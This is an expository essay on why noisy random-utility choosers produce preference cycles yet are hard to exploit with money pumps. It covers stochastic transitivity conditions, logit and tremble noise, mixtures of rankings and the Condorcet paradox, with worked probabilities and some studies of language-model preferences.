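# Why noisy random-utility choosers show cycles yet resist money pumps

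## Random choice, cycles and the money pump

In decision theory, preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Economists and philosophers mostly treat this as a minimum condition of rational preference, since without it the options can't be ranked. Recorded choices often violate the condition. People and language models sometimes choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. The standard worry is that a trader could exploit such a cycle with what philosophers call a money pump, charging the chooser a small fee for each swap until they are back to the item they started with.

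However, choices also vary at random, and random variation alone produces cycles. A chooser with a stable ranking of A, then B, then C might pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and A over C 86% of the time. If each question is asked once and the answers are independent, they form a cycle about 14% of the time. A bookie who finds one of these cycles in the records and starts trading on it may well lose money. The chooser decides afresh at every offer and usually refuses to swap A for C, especially when the swap carries a fee, while each offer costs the bookie something to make. But some bad swaps still go through, and a bookie whose offers cost little enough will profit from them.

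### The classic pump

The first example of a money pump is about academic salaries. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than the $500 difference in pay. But he prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the rank. His department head offers him the associate post instead of the assistant one for $25, and then the full professorship for another $25. After Mr. S. accepts both offers, the department head tells him that he could also have the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship. Davidson and his co-authors credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

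Suppose the chooser holds A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The bookie offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, each time for a fee f. As Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the pump assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a little to get it. If f is smaller than the smallest of the three margins, the chooser accepts every trade. One lap costs 3f, and n laps cost 3nf, provided the margins do not shrink as the chooser loses money. At $25 a trade, Mr. S. loses $75 a lap. After seven laps he has paid $525, which is more than the difference in salary between one post and the next.

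This may not be quite the point of the 1955 paper. It explicitly argues that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and that Mr. S. has no such option. Gustafsson doubts that the story was supposed to show someone paying for what he could have kept for free, though that has become the usual reading. He traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

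### Why choice needs probabilities

Unlike Mr. S., real choosers do not give the same answer every time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky's observation from 1969 that "people often choose x in some instances and y in others." Tversky concluded that preference itself should be defined probabilistically. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling step then picks one. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, point out that this variability does not by itself indicate irrational choice in either people or models.

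The basic quantity is P(a,b), the chance that the chooser picks a when offered a and b together, so P(b,a) is 1 − P(a,b). Small letters stand for any items, and capitals for three particular ones. An experimenter has to estimate a person's P(a,b) from many repeated choices. For some language models, a researcher can read it directly from the token probabilities, as Wasson and colleagues did. For Mr. S., the extreme case, P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) all equal 1.

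Here P(a,b) is a single chooser's probability, not a share of choices pooled across people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) illustrates the difference: if A gets 60% of the choices, everyone may be choosing A with probability 0.6, or 60% of people may always choose A while the rest never do. Pooled shares can form a cycle even when every individual has a fixed, transitive ranking.

### Four conditions on the probabilities

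When choices are probabilistic, "transitive" can mean several things. Four conditions are relevant here, and the first three apply whenever P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): P(a,c) is at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: P(a,c) is at least as large as the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c).
- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): P(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of the two.
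- Triangle inequality: P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) is at most 1, for every ordering of the three items.

He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, illustrate the differences with P(A,B) = 0.6 and P(B,C) = 0.8. With these values, WST requires P(A,C) to be at least 0.5, moderate transitivity at least 0.6 and SST at least 0.8. (He and Natenzon's version of the moderate condition is slightly stricter, so exactly 0.6 would fail.) The triangle inequality requires 0.6 + 0.8 − P(A,C) ≤ 1, so P(A,C) must be at least 0.4.

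| P(A,C) | Triangle inequality | WST | Moderate | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.45 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.55 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.70 | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.86 | holds | holds | holds | holds |

SST implies moderate transitivity, which implies WST. The triangle inequality has a different basis. It holds for any mixture of rankings, in which the chooser follows a transitive ranking drawn at random for each choice, because a ranking that puts a above b and b above c must put a above c. If a ranking gains 1 point for putting a above b, gains 1 for putting b above c, and loses 1 for putting a above c, it can't score more than 1. The average score over the mixture therefore can't exceed 1 either, and that average is the left-hand side of the inequality. Conversely, *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality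 Using Measurement Axioms* notes that for up to five items, if all the triangle inequalities hold, some mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities. With six or more items, further conditions are needed.

The triangle inequality looks like the weakest of the four conditions in the table only because of the numbers used there. In fact, neither WST nor the triangle inequality implies the other. If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 0.9 and P(A,C) is 0.6, WST holds, but the triangle sum is 1.2 and the inequality fails. Wasson and colleagues give the opposite case, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so the sum is only 0.8 but WST fails. Moderate transitivity does imply the triangle inequality, because if P(A,C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities, the sum cannot exceed the larger one, which is at most 1.

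SST is a demanding condition, and real choosers often break it. He and Natenzon retell an example from the statistician L. J. Savage in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A second bicycle is identical to the first except that it has a bell, and the child would always choose it over the first. SST then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, which is implausible because a bell is such a small improvement. Female túngara frogs also broke SST when choosing between mating calls in an experiment by Lea and Ryan. They chose call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. These rates satisfy moderate transitivity, but SST would require B over C in at least 84% of trials. The figures show no cycle, so a failure of SST alone does not give a bookie a loop to trade on.

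### Two meanings of "random utility"

The phrase "random utility model" has two senses. In the narrow sense, each item has one stable utility, and each choice adds independent, identically distributed noise to it. A plainer name for this is the fixed-ranking model. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both examples, with different noise distributions. The probability of choosing a over b, P(a,b), depends only on the utility of a minus that of b, and never falls as this difference increases. If a ranks above b and b above c, the difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, so P(a,c) is at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c). The narrow sense therefore implies strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

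In the broad sense, the chooser maximises a utility drawn from any joint distribution. The noise on one item may be correlated with the noise on another, or the whole ranking may change between choices. Wasson and colleagues use the term this way. If exact ties never occur, such a model is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. It guarantees the triangle inequality but not even WST, as the case of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 shows.

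The two senses of "random utility model" are easy to confuse. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) defines random utility models as stable scores plus independent noise and states that all of them satisfy SST. This is true under the paper's definition but false under the broad one. The paper finds that language models' choices violate SST by more than sampling error can explain, and it proposes a mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings instead. That mixture is itself a random utility model in the broad sense, so the evidence counts against a single noisy ranking but not against random utility in general.

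A related mistake is to infer SST from the way language models sample. The softmax rule divides the model's token scores by the sampling temperature T, which controls how random the output is, and converts the results into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with T as the scale of the noise. But this result covers one prompt at a time, and a model could still score A differently when the alternative is B than when it is C. Deriving SST requires the further assumption that utilities are stable across pairs, which only experiments can test.

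### Three meanings of "cycle"

An observed cycle, meaning A over B, B over C and C over A in one pass of single choices, is weak evidence of anything. Someone who tosses a fair coin for each pair produces a cycle in a quarter of all passes and looks transitive in the rest. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) make a similar point about less crude random procedures. Several of these give transitive answers fairly often with three options, so a low count of cycles does not prove that a stable ranking lies behind the choices.

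A chooser has a majority cycle when P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) are all above 1/2, which violates weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Because these are probabilities, finding a cycle in a human chooser takes many repetitions of each question. Ruling one out also takes care. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, observes that the usual tests assume WST holds and look for evidence against it, so finding no violation may simply reflect too little data. Toyoda's test starts from the assumption that WST fails, so rejecting that assumption is positive evidence for WST.

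Mr. S. has a cycle in his underlying preferences: at a single moment, he prefers each post to the next and the last to the first. His choices are evidence of this cycle but can't prove it, because he makes the three choices at different times and each could come from a ranking that is rational at that moment. Davidson and colleagues already recognized this problem, and would have reconsidered their verdict on him had they learned that he changed his mind about two of the posts between choices.

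Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a majority cycle, which violates WST, does not imply intransitive preference, since a chooser whose transitive ranking varies can produce one. Violating the triangle inequality does not imply intransitive preference either. No mixture of rankings can violate it, but the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 do, and Si explains them with one fixed ranking and a pair, A and C, that is unusually hard to compare. Probabilities that violate both WST and the triangle inequality, like those in the table's top row, rule out a pure mixture of rankings and any single ranking that the chooser follows at least half the time. They still do not prove that preferences are intransitive, since a chooser might combine changing rankings with errors that differ from pair to pair.

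### What the bookie needs

The bookie makes money only if the chooser accepts trades. Mr. S. accepts all three offers. The noisy chooser from the opening example, who ranks A above B above C, gives up A for C with probability 0.14, C for B with probability 0.8 and B for A with probability 0.6. Even if the fee is too small to affect these probabilities, this chooser accepts three offers in a row less than 7% of the time. The bookie can repeat a refused offer, but completing the cycle then takes about ten offers on average, compared with three for Mr. S.

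Three fees therefore have to cover the cost of ten offers. The bookie could charge more, but a higher fee makes the chooser less likely to accept each swap. The pump's success depends on the profit per offer, which is the expected fee income minus the cost of making the offer. Noise makes the chooser refuse some good trades and accept some bad ones.

The bookie also has to know which item the chooser holds, which swaps are likely to succeed and, if the ranking changes, which ranking is in force. Gustafsson argues that a money pump shows irrationality only if the chooser knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. A chooser with that knowledge can escape the simple pump. Suppose that only the last trade carries a fee. A chooser holding C can see that accepting B leads to paying for A, but prefers C to A minus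 the fee, and so stops at C and pays nothing. Gustafsson constructs other series of offers that catch even a chooser who looks ahead. A bookie who only wants money doesn't need these if the chooser considers each offer on its own. The bookie can also profit from better information, but such profits are poor evidence that the chooser's preferences are cyclic.

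## One fixed ranking with random errors

In the fixed-ranking model, the value of each item never changes, so any cycle must come from random error. Allowing for some error is realistic. According to Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when they face the same options again, whether minutes or days later.

The most convenient fixed-ranking model is the logit model. Write u_a for the utility of item a, measured in money, and s for the noise scale. Then

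P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)/s)).

If the two items are equally good, the chooser picks each half the time. If a is worth s more than b, the chooser picks a 73% of the time, and if it is worth 3s more, 95% of the time. With s at $1, someone who values a mug at $5 and a pen at $4 takes the pen about one time in four. Choices approach coin tosses as s grows, and errors disappear as s shrinks toward zero.

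### Why the ranking survives the noise

The formula is easier to handle as odds. Dividing P(a,b) by P(b,a) gives the odds of choosing a over b, which are exp((u_a − u_b)/s). Because differences in utility add up, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c.

Because odds multiply in the logit model, it satisfies WST and SST, like every fixed-ranking model. If P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, both odds are at least 1, so their product, the odds of a over c, is at least as large as either. P(a,c) is therefore at least as large as both P(a,b) and P(b,c). The logit model is stricter than SST, because any two of the probabilities determine the third. In the opening example, odds of 1.5 for A over B (60%) and 4 for B over C (80%) imply odds of 6 for A over C (86%).

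Luce's 1959 choice model is the same model in different notation. It gives each item a positive weight w, and the chooser picks a over b with probability w_a/(w_a + w_b). Setting w_a = exp(u_a/s) gives the logit formula, which is also the Bradley–Terry formula. The chooser in the opening example has weights of 6, 4 and 1.

In Thurstone's 1927 psychological model, each item produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks the item with the stronger sensation. In the standard version, the variation follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every item. If it instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the model gives Luce's formula. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount an argument by Thompson and Singh about when to expect each distribution. A sensation that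 reflects the average of many small stimuli is close to normally distributed, while one that reflects only the strongest of them typically follows a Gumbel distribution. The two models usually fit data about equally well, but they make different predictions about the direction of cycles.

*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) gives a short proof, for weak stochastic transitivity (WST) alone, that covers every fixed-ranking model. The difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so the item with the higher utility wins more than half the time.

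"The same distribution" is essential, as Makhijani and Ugander show with dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has six 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. Each die beats the next two-thirds of the time, and D beats A just as often. The rolls are independent, and each die's average stays fixed. But B always gives 3 while the others vary a lot, which is enough to create a majority cycle. A chooser who is sure about the value of some items and unsure about others could therefore violate WST even if no item's average value changes.

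### How often cycles appear

Suppose the chooser ranks A above B above C, with a gap of s between neighbours, and answers each of the three questions once. The answers form a cycle if the chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A, or makes all three choices the other way round. If the answers are independent, the first cycle has probability 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119, or 6.4%, and the second has probability 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881, also 6.4%. In total, 12.7% of passes through the three questions produce a cycle.

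| Gap between neighbours | P(A,B) and P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Chance of an observed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5s | 62.2% | 73.1% | 20.8% |
| s | 73.1% | 88.1% | 12.7% |
| 2s | 88.1% | 98.2% | 2.8% |
| 3s | 95.3% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

Cycles are therefore common among items of similar value and rare otherwise. A longer questionnaire also makes at least one cycle more likely. Someone who answers questions about 20 separate triples, all with gaps of s, has a 93% chance of producing at least one.

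No chooser who satisfies SST and answers independently can exceed the 25% cycle rate in the top row. Let p be the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C), and q the smaller. SST implies that the chooser picks C over A with probability at most 1 − p. The chance of a cycle is highest when that probability is exactly 1 − p, where it equals pq(1 − p) + (1 − p)(1 − q)p. This simplifies to p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. A true long-run cycle rate above 25% therefore rules out the whole fixed-ranking model, whatever the shape of the noise. Under WST alone, the rate can reach 50%, as it does when P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both 1 and P(A,C) is 1/2.

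Asking each question many times and taking the majority choice makes cycles much rarer when the utilities differ. With gaps of s and 11 choices per pair, the sample majorities form a cycle 0.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for single choices.

At exact indifference, however, repetition does not make cycles rarer. With an odd number of choices per pair there are no ties, and each sample majority is equally likely to go either way. The three majorities are then three fair coin tosses, so the cycle rate stays at a quarter whether the experimenter asks each question once or 1,001 times. Only the size of the majorities changes, shrinking towards 50%. Near-indifference is almost as hard to detect. If A is worth only 0.1s more than B, the chooser picks A 52.5% of the time, and the experimenter needs about 1,100 choices for a 95% chance that the sample majority favours A. An experimenter who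 looks only at which option won each pair, and not by how much, can easily mistake indifference for cyclic preferences.

There is also some disagreement about whether an indifferent chooser is irrational. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) propose a measure that treats an option as acceptable if its probability is at least a given fraction of the most likely option's. They vary the fraction and check whether the acceptable options always fit a preference ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked. The Luce model gets the highest possible score, and so does choosing everything with equal probability, since someone indifferent between all the options might behave this way. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that an earlier measure by Apesteguia and Ballester ranks the same uniform chooser last because it doesn't allow for indifference. The higher score seems more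 sensible if the chooser really is indifferent, but choice frequencies alone cannot show whether indifference explains the randomness.

### Why logit cycles run both ways equally often

It was no coincidence that the two directions had the same probability in the calculation above. In terms of Luce's weights, the chance of picking a over b, b over c and c over a is

w_a w_b w_c / ((w_a + w_b)(w_b + w_c)(w_c + w_a)).

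Reversing all three choices leaves both the top and the bottom of this fraction unchanged. Hence

P(a,b) P(b,c) P(c,a) = P(b,a) P(c,b) P(a,c).

Under logit noise, a cycle is equally likely in either direction, a property Luce and Suppes called the product rule. With weights of 6, 4 and 1, each direction has a probability of 24/350, or 6.9%. One direction takes a single error between the best and worst items, while the other takes two errors between neighbouring items. The probabilities match because the odds against the single large error equal the product of the odds against the two smaller ones.

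Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, call probabilities "arbitrage free" when this property holds around every loop, and prove that it does if and only if the probabilities have the logit form for some set of ratings. The name could be misleading here because it refers to a bet on which direction a cycle will run, which nobody can expect to win at even odds. A money pump is a different arrangement, in which a bookie charges a fee for every accepted swap.

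The product rule also determines whether repeated free swaps move the chooser around a cycle in the long run. Suppose the chooser holds one of the three items, and at each step a trader picks one of the other two at random and offers it in exchange. The chooser accepts b for a with probability P(b,a). The holdings form a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the item the chooser holds now. By Kolmogorov's criterion, such a chain has no net circulation in the long run exactly when the probabilities around every loop have the same product in both directions. The trader's random pick contributes the same factor of 1/2 to each step, so this condition holds exactly when the product rule does.

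*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives the proof for any number of items, and shows that the time spent with each item is proportional to its weight. The chooser with weights of 6, 4 and 1 holds A 6/11 of the time, B 4/11 and C 1/11. In every 1,000 offers, the chooser swaps A for B about 109 times and B for A about 109 times. The chooser also swaps between B and C about 36 times each way, and between A and C about 39 times each way. Hamilton and colleagues describe the same process in a pub where the winner of each game of pool stays at the table. If each new opponent is chosen at random, each player's share of the time as champion is proportional to their strength.

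This chooser still accepts about 37% of the offers despite the lack of net circulation, and a trader who charged a tiny fee would collect it on each swap. The lack of net circulation depends on the offers being random. A bookie who offers only C for A, B for C and A for B can still lead the chooser round in that direction, at about ten offers per lap, as calculated earlier.

### Errors that favour one direction

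Some errors don't depend on how much is at stake. In a tremble model, the chooser picks the worse item with the same probability on every question, perhaps through a slip of the hand or a lapse in attention. Suppose this happens 20% of the time and the ranking is A, then B, then C. The chooser picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The opposite cycle requires two errors and has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. The first cycle is four times as common as the second, even though the ranking is transitive. The choice probabilities also satisfy both WST and SST, since the chooser picks the better item 80% of the time in every pair.

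The table below compares three kinds of noise, each set so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 80%.

| Noise | P(A,C) | A over B, B over C, C over A | B over A, C over B, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Thurstone) | 95.4% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Logit (Luce) | 94.1% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Tremble | 80.0% | 12.8% | 3.2% |

Normal noise makes large errors slightly rarer than logit noise does, so the cycle with two small errors is more common than the cycle with one large error. A tremble makes large errors as common as small ones, so the cycle with one large error is more common. Even logit choosers produce one cycle more often than the other if an experimenter records the majority choice for each pair instead of a single choice. With gaps of s and 11 choices per pair, the cycle with two small errors appears about three times as often as the other.

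A trembling chooser's holdings also circulate. Under the same random offers of free swaps, someone with a 20% error rate completes, on average, one net lap from A to C to B and back to A every 45 offers. The chooser mistakenly swaps A for C, then correctly swaps C for B and B for A. Someone who saw only the trades might conclude that the chooser prefers C to A.

Error rates can also differ from pair to pair, which can make the imbalance much larger. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, credits this point to Sopher and Gigliotti's *Intransitive cycles* (1993). If the ranking of A, B, C stays the same but the error rate is 5% for A and B, 25% for B and C, and 20% for A and C, one cycle appears in 14.3% of passes and the other in 1%. A chooser with one fixed ranking can therefore produce an imbalance of about 14 to 1. These probabilities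 violate SST but satisfy moderate transitivity, a pattern that He and Natenzon describe as a robust finding in real choices.

Asymmetric cycles are therefore weak evidence of cyclic preference. They count against pure logit noise, but few people would expect that model to be exactly right. Asking all three questions again gives better evidence. If a chooser errs 20% of the time, independently on each answer, two answers to the same question will disagree 32% of the time, so the disagreement rate reveals the error rate even when the true preference is unknown. The transitive trembler gives the more common cycle on both passes only 1.6% of the time, while someone with the same error rate whose preferences really run in that cycle does so 26% of the time.

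Birnbaum used repeated choices to estimate separate error rates for each pair of gambles, and still found convincing evidence of cyclic preferences in three of 11 sets. But the method assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, and a person who remembers their first answers may repeat a cycle that began as an error.

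## An adviser whose ranking changes from day to day

Cycles can also come from a chooser who never makes an error but whose ranking changes. In the standard example, from *Transitivity of preferences*, a PhD student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week. Each time he offers her two of three places on campus: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, she has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times, and Jim starts to doubt her rationality. She explains that she always picks the place closer to where she teaches that day, and that she teaches in a different building on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

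| Day | Ranking by distance | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Each row follows a single ranking, and a ranking by distance can't be cyclic. But if each pair comes up equally often on each day, P(A,B) and P(B,C) are 2/3 while P(A,C) is only 1/3. These majorities form a cycle, so weak stochastic transitivity (WST) fails. The triangle inequality only just holds, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1.

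The triangle inequality also limits the sum of P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) to 2, so no mixture of rankings can make all three greater than 2/3. Longer circles allow stronger majorities. With ten places and ten equally likely rankings, each starting one place further round the circle, every place ranks above the next 90% of the time.

Jim considers switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices look more sensible and satisfy WST, but no mixture of rankings can produce them. If he ranks B above A 10% of the time and C above B 10% of the time, then he must rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time. He should therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time, however often his ranking changes.

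*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) includes a test that shows the problem another way. Suppose someone offers all three places at once. A chooser who follows a ranking takes A only when A ranks above both B and C, so the share for A can't exceed P(A,B) or P(A,C). For Bob's adviser, the limits are 70% for A, 10% for B and 10% for C. They add up to only 90%, but his shares must add up to 100% because he has to choose something every time. For Jim's adviser, the limits are a third each, which add up to exactly 100%.

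Jim's adviser violates WST but satisfies the triangle inequality, and Bob's does the reverse, so neither condition implies the other. *Transitivity of preferences* calls the triangle inequality the more restrictive of the two, meaning that it allows fewer sets of probabilities. If the three probabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, WST holds 75% of the time and the triangle inequality 67% of the time. Only one in six majority cycles satisfies the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings can't explain most of them.

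Regenwetter and colleagues say that Bob's adviser is the only one whose rationality there is reason to question. Even that may be unfair to him, since a fixed ranking with error rates of 10% for each neighbouring pair and 30% for A and C would give the same choices. The pure mixture model does not allow for errors. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects that people who lift a 100-gram and a 105-gram gold coin once each will judge the lighter one heavier about 20% of the time. The model would have to treat this as an occasional preference for less gold.

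### Days as voters

The adviser's three rankings, one for each building, match those of the three voters in a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority rule produces a cycle even though no voter's own ranking contains one.

The paradox can mislead anyone who pools choices across people. The priority heuristic, a rule for choosing between gambles, predicts cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise a 2006 defence of the heuristic that relied on how many majority choices it predicted correctly. A theory that predicted a cycle for Condorcet's three voters would get all three majority choices right but one choice wrong for each voter.

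Pooled choices can still be informative, because a group of people with different fixed rankings is also a mixture of rankings, so its choices should satisfy the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 pooled data sets. Twelve fell outside the limits for a mixture, but only four did so significantly at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. The test assumes that all the choices are independent, but Birnbaum points out that one of a person's answers helps predict the others.

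How often the adviser changes her ranking matters as much as pooling. If she draws one of her three rankings at random for each question, one pass through the three questions gives the cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 8/27, and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. The total is 1/3, and *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) proves that no mixture of rankings can exceed it when the draws are independent. The limit under strong stochastic transitivity (SST) was 1/4, so a true cycle rate between 1/4 and 1/3 rules out the fixed-ranking model, which always satisfies SST. Such a rate is consistent with a mixture, and also with a stable ranking whose error rates differ from pair to pair, since these can violate SST.

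On her actual timetable, the rate could be anything from zero to 100%. If Jim asked all three questions on the same day, he would never see a cycle. If he always asked about A and B on Monday, B and C on Wednesday, and A and C on Friday, he would see one every week.

### Dice with the same average

The adviser's rankings change because all three distances depend on where she is. Majority cycles can also arise when the value of each item varies independently of the others, as with Efron's four dice. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this possibility in 1959 with the example of steel bars picked at random and compared for strength. Makhijani and Ugander also use three dice in which die A shows 2, 4 or 9, die B shows 1, 6 or 8, and die C shows 3, 5 or 7, all with equal probability. A beats B in five of the nine pairs of rolls, B beats C in five, and C beats A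 in five.

All three dice average 5, but their distributions have different shapes. A is usually a little below average and occasionally far above it, B is the mirror image of A, and C stays closer to the middle. A chooser whose utilities varied like this would have a majority cycle, choosing each item over the next 5/9 of the time, even though the items were equally good on average.

Such a chooser still follows a mixture of rankings, because each roll of all three dice puts them in order. Of the 27 possible rolls, eight give the order BCA, five each give ABC, ACB and CAB, and two each give BAC and CBA. The triangle sum is 5/9 + 5/9 − 4/9, or 2/3, well below the limit. With fresh rolls for every question, 25.9% of passes produce a cycle, only slightly more than SST allows.

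Independent values can't produce a cycle as strong as the adviser's. With three items, the smallest of the three majorities can be at most (√5 − 1)/2, or 61.8%, below her 66.7%. Her distances aren't independent, since moving closer to one place can take her further from another. Makhijani and Ugander also cite Trybuła's result that independent values can never push every majority above 75%, no matter how many items are in the circle. Dependent values have no limit below 100%.

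Someone who knows the odds could use them to form a preference that really is cyclic. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who will reward the broker whose portfolio earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. All three average $3 million. A manager who compares two at a time and picks the likelier winner will choose A over B, B over C and C over A every time. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, treat this as Condorcet's paradox within one person and argue that such choices can be justified.

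Butler and Pogrebna also designed 11 sets of lotteries with the dice in mind and tested them on 100 students. In one set, lottery X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. On this set, 59% of the students produced a cycle the first time and 60% the second, far more than the one-third limit for independently drawn rankings. In the other ten sets the rate was between 4% and 35%. But the most common cycle in the first set was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the opposite of what a preference for the likelier winner predicts. The dice helped find lotteries that produce cycles, but they don't seem to explain why people cycle.

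### What a bookie earns when the ranking changes

Suppose the adviser holds a pass to one of the three places, and a bookie offers to let her trade A for C, C for B, and B for A. Each swap carries a small fee, and she accepts any swap for a nearer place. If she held C on a Monday, she would trade it for B and then trade B for A. She would then refuse to trade A for C, because A is the nearest place. She would trade only once if she started with B, and not at all if she started with A. She can move up a ranking of three places at most twice, so the bookie collects at most two fees while the ranking lasts.

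The trades resume when the ranking changes. On Wednesday she holds A, which is now the furthest place, and pays to swap it for C and then C for B. On Friday she pays to swap B for A and then A for C. By the end of the following Monday she is back at A, having gone round the circle twice and paid six fees.

Her money does get her the nearest place at the end of each day. But she pays twice as much as necessary, because direct swaps from A to B, B to C and C to A would have taken her to the same places for three fees. The benefit also depends on her using the pass before her ranking changes again. If she can't, we also have to ask whether a changed preference counts as a loss, as we do when someone sells a lottery ticket and buys it back.

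The bookie's income depends on how often the adviser's ranking changes between offers. Just before each offer, she has a chance r of replacing her ranking with one drawn at random from the same three. The bookie always offers the next item round the circle and repeats the offer if she refuses.

She holds her least preferred item only if the ranking is new and puts that item last, which has probability r/3. She holds her middle item either because a new ranking puts it second, with probability r/3, or because she traded up from the worst item at the previous offer and kept the same ranking, with probability (1 − r)r/3. She accepts the offer in all three cases, so in the long run she accepts a fraction r(1 − r/3) of offers. The profit per offer is the fee times this fraction, minus the cost of making the offer.

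| Chance of a new draw before each offer (r) | Offers accepted | Average offers per lap | Fee needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 4.5 | 1.5 times the offer cost |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 7.2 | 2.4 times |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 31 | 10.3 times |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 301 | 100 times |
| 0 | 0% | no complete lap | impossible |

These figures assume that the fee is too small to affect her choices. In every row except the last, her long-run choice probabilities are the same 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The probabilities alone are therefore a very poor guide to what a bookie could earn from her. She ranges from much easier to exploit than the noisy chooser in the opening example, who takes about ten offers per lap, to almost impossible to exploit.

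A chooser who rolled the three dice afresh for each offer would accept 5/9 of offers, so a lap of three swaps would take 5.4 offers on average. If the rolls represent changing tastes, each swap brings something the chooser wants more at that moment. But if they represent errors in judging three equally good items, the chooser pays for swaps that bring no benefit.

People's rankings seem to persist for a while. Birnbaum reanalysed an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues in which 18 volunteers faced the same pairs of gambles 20 times. For 15 of them, repetitions close together in time were more alike than repetitions far apart, a result that would happen by chance only about four times in a thousand. In another experiment, a few people followed one order perfectly for at least two rounds of questions and later followed the exact opposite order for at least two. Cha, Choi and colleagues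 (2013), in *Reply*, dispute Birnbaum's later tests of whether repeated choices are independent, objecting that the tests have unknown false-positive rates and that the results do not replicate within participants. If Birnbaum is right about persistence, a bookie making rapid offers would face something closer to the lower rows of the table.

### What the choice frequencies leave open

A chooser can satisfy the triangle inequality without having transitive preferences. Birnbaum describes someone who answers all three questions in each of 100 blocks. In 66 blocks this person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 all three choices are reversed. Every block is cyclic, but the overall frequencies are almost the same as the adviser's and satisfy the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a mixture of intransitive preferences, but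 favour transitive rankings as the simpler explanation.

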